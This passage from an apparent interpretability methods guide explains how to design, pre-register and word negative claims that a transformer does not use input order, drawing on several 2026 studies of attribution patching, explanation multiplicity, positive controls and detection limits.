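2. Count the individual outputs that change when the order changes, preferably on items where order determines the answer. Clear changes refute invariance, and this test needs no access to the activations.
3. Run the planned search on a positive control, and improve the search before going on if it fails there.
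4. For a claim about use, resample activations. For a claim about absence, train probes.
5. Leave distributed alignment search until last. It needs an output that depends on order, several starting points and an untrained network for comparison.

A low estimate from attribution patching is, alone, a poor reason to conclude that a component doesn't use order. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches without carrying them out. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared these estimates with measured effects in five small, fully trained transformers. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three of the five were negative. In a larger model, Pythia-70m, the correlation was 0.05. McCann attributes this to gradients being small and noisy once training has converged. These experiments replaced activations with their averages, so the estimates may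 be more accurate for swaps between orderings.

### What to fix before looking

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model by making different reasonable choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings for finding the components behind GPT-2 small's performance on sentences about Mary and John. Of these, 7,561 produced a result, and a fixed rule turned each result into a statement about where the computation happens and how many components it involves. Two results picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the computation mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Some statements differed only in the number of components, but results of equal size still disagreed about location 27.1% of the time. The study covers one model and one task,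 but it is a reason for caution about any claim of the form "not used after layer $n$".

Researchers who hope to show that order is absent may be tempted to stop early or settle for an insensitive test, whereas those who hope to find an effect can keep trying until something works. A plan for a negative claim should therefore fix the *minimum* effort as well as the rule for success. The minimum should specify which order variables to test, at which sites, with which probes and from how many starting points.

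In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) recommends choosing sites on separate development items, based on what the activations at each site represent rather than how well an intervention works there. The researcher then analyses the test items only once. For a negative claim, testing every layer is safer still if the model is small enough.

Margins need a number and a verdict for every outcome. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and judged each prediction by where its confidence interval fell relative to that threshold. Sion also provided for having too little data. With fewer than 180 usable pairs, or pairs from fewer than 100 groups of related graphs, the verdict would have been "insufficient" whatever the scores were. (The test had 293 pairs.)

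The plan should include detection limits, because a test can pass its positive control and still be too weak to detect a plausible effect. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to sound, reported a null result for individual participants, and its controls worked. A power calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

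The control also has to work at the site being tested. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how far certain directions lay within a subspace for moral content, at a token just before a model's answer. Directions known to represent moral content scored 0.40 to 0.47, but random directions could reach 0.557. A low score at that token therefore couldn't show that moral content was absent.

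McCann set numerical pass marks before the analysis, for an account of how a small transformer processes nested brackets:

| Comparison between the account and the network | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Difference in weights (mean squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
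| Predicted and measured effects of removing components (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The first result missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold. The three passes are much less informative because they were guaranteed, as McCann acknowledges. The account consisted of the network's own weights rearranged, so the difference in weights had to be zero. For the correlations, McCann had replaced attribution patching with a method whose predictions are mathematically identical to the measured effects, apart from rounding. Setting a threshold in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit the result, but it only provides a test if the result could have failed. For order, a simple way to check that the criterion can fail is to apply it to the copying network.

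### What to disclose

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal conclusion. They audited ten well-known papers, including the studies of Alpaca and of subspace illusions. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight fully or partly substituted a measure, such as alignment accuracy or the effect of an ablation, for an argument about why that measure supported the causal claim.

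Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. An extension to thirty papers also found no such section, but the coders had only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would be unlikely to mention a section of the main text. The argument doesn't depend on the counts, though, because a reader can't judge whether an unchanged output means the model doesn't use the information being tested without knowing what the researcher assumed.

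Under the proposal, authors should say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. In the constructed case, one assumption is that the replaced vectors are the only route from the input to the decoder, which the architecture guarantees. Another is that resampling changes the order in the vectors. The copying networks support this, and a probe on the alphabetiser's resampled vectors after layer 2 could test it directly.

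Readers also need to know which analyses the researcher planned. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each of its analyses as pre-registered, exploratory, a pilot, or added later with a decision rule written before the result was known. It also reports disappointing outcomes, listing a gain of 6.4 points as "unclear" because the threshold was 8.25, and one analysis as "unscorable" because its sanity check failed.

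### How to word the claim

A negative claim should name the smallest effect that the test could have detected. Reblitz-Richardson nearly does this, reporting "no coupling detectable above" a cosine of 0.10 between two directions in the language model OLMo-3-7B. But 0.10 appears to be the measured value, while the threshold for standing out from random directions was 0.41. The claim should use 0.41, because the test would also have missed a cosine of 0.3.

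Eftekharizadeh would allow a failed test to support only the conclusion "not established", and only for the intervention, site, outcome measure and strength tested. This is right when the test's power is unknown, but too strict for the constructed case, where the interval excludes changes in more than 1% of outputs and the same intervention has a very large effect on the copying networks. Sion more reasonably holds that a null result from a sufficiently sensitive test must be able to count against a specific hypothesis.

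A strong claim for the constructed case could read:

On lists of four different letters, letter order after encoder layer 2 affects no more than 1% of these ten alphabetising transformers' outputs. Replacing all letter vectors at that point with vectors from other orderings changed at most 0.8% of outputs (upper limit 0.90%), compared with 99.6% in ten copying networks.

The result is strong because it rules out an effect of a stated size, in any form that the replacement disturbs. It does not cover layers 1 and 2, longer lists or other networks. If all ten networks tested pass, the researcher can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of networks trained this way would pass.

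If the researcher has only a shuffle test on 500 items, a weaker claim is appropriate:

> Shuffling lowered accuracy by 0.2 points (90% interval: 2.1 points lower to 1.7 points higher), and 7% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. We did not examine the activations or run a positive control, so this result does not show whether the model represents order.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of language models that turn written theories into programs, also acknowledges the limits of its null result. It rules out two technical faults as the cause, but reports that it had no positive control and so did not measure what the test could have detected.
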